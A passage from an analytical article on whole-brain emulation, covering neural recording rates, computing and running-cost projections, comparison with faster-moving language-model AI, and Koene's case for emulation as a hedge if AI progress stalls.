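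The largest disagreement is about recordings. Researchers can now record a million mouse neurons about twice a second, which is 2 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that a whole mouse brain needs 14 billion per second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade, so it doubles every 4.3 years. On that trend, it would reach the mouse figure in about 55 years and the human figure in about 99, close to the survey's 2125.

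Schons's estimate of the late 2040s is possible only if researchers learn to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, so that they never have to record the whole brain. He calls this approach speculative. Whether it works could change the date by 75 years or more, while a thousandfold error in the estimate of computing power would change it by 17 years.

### AI that isn't built on brains

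Other AI is advancing much faster. The computing power behind leading language models was still doubling more than twice a year in late 2026. By Schons's count, the largest known data center could run about 75 simple simulations of a human brain, but its owner uses it for ordinary AI. Cotra's updated model gives 2030 for human-level AI, almost two decades before Schons's date for a human emulation.

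AI could speed up emulation, as it already has for proofreading and for getting a fly into *Minecraft*. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work is physical. Someone has to preserve, expand, stain and image the tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast they can go. Destroying a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse would also be reckless. Even if human-level AI did all the thinking, an emulation would probably arrive at least a year after that AI, and better AI would be available by then.

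A correction to the computing estimate would matter most for running costs. If 20,000 chips could match a real brain's speed, running them at about $1 per hour each would cost $20,000 an hour. Prices would have to fall 200-fold to reach $100 an hour, AI Impacts' threshold for competing with a well-paid person.

| Computing needed | Fall in price required | Year at 1.7 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
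| Schons's figure | 200-fold | 2038 |
| Ten times more | 2,000-fold | 2044 |
| A thousand times more | 200,000-fold | 2055 |

If the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, it would be cheap enough to use immediately in the first two cases. In the third, it would be used for research for several years before it was worth employing. If memory determines the price, even an emulation matching Schons's figure wouldn't be affordable until after 2060.

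An emulation has to compete with other AI as well as with people. One emulated brain would use as much hardware as 1,000 copies of the 20-chip language model described earlier, each serving many users. For most intellectual work, emulation looks uncompetitive at any plausible computing cost.

Only work that specifically calls for a human mind remains. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped AI derived from human brains might share human values. He is less sure now, given how fast AI is developing. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, so they wouldn't be copies of anyone in particular. That would rule out copying a few trusted individuals to oversee more powerful AI.

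### Emulation as a hedge

The best argument for working on emulation anyway is that the rest of AI might stall. Koene makes this argument in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024), written for Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation. He starts from a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI companies are using up gains they can make only once. They can raise spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion or more, but they can't repeat that increase, and chips can become specialized for AI only once. If this growth doesn't produce human-level AI by the early 2030s, progress could become much slower.

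In that case, Koene argues, AI would need new ideas, and the brain is a likely place to find them. He wants researchers to study whole brains because different regions seem to use different algorithms, which together may achieve what no single algorithm could. Emulating real circuits from scans would also let researchers follow one thought from beginning to end and test their explanations directly.

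Koene wrote in June 2024 that a few years would show whether the stall was coming. By late 2026 it hadn't come, although the cost of data centers was starting to strain even the largest companies. That makes the hedge less likely to be useful than it seemed when he proposed it, but it's cheap. The useful ideas might come from a fly or a fish, and Schons's figure of $100 million for an animal of that size is a tiny fraction of what companies spend on a large data center.

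Emulation could also matter if governments paused the development of more powerful AI long enough for emulation to catch up. A system with recognizably human motives might then be worth its high running cost. The pause would have to last decades on Schons's timeline, or at least a year or so if existing AI could do most of the research.

A thousandfold error in the computing estimate matters more if AI stalls, as Koene fears. The late-2040s computing budgets look affordable assuming chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate. Aschenbrenner puts the older pace of Moore's law at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. At that pace, a thousandfold error would mean a delay of 20 to 30 years instead of 17, and the delay could be longer if AI companies stopped buying so many new chips.
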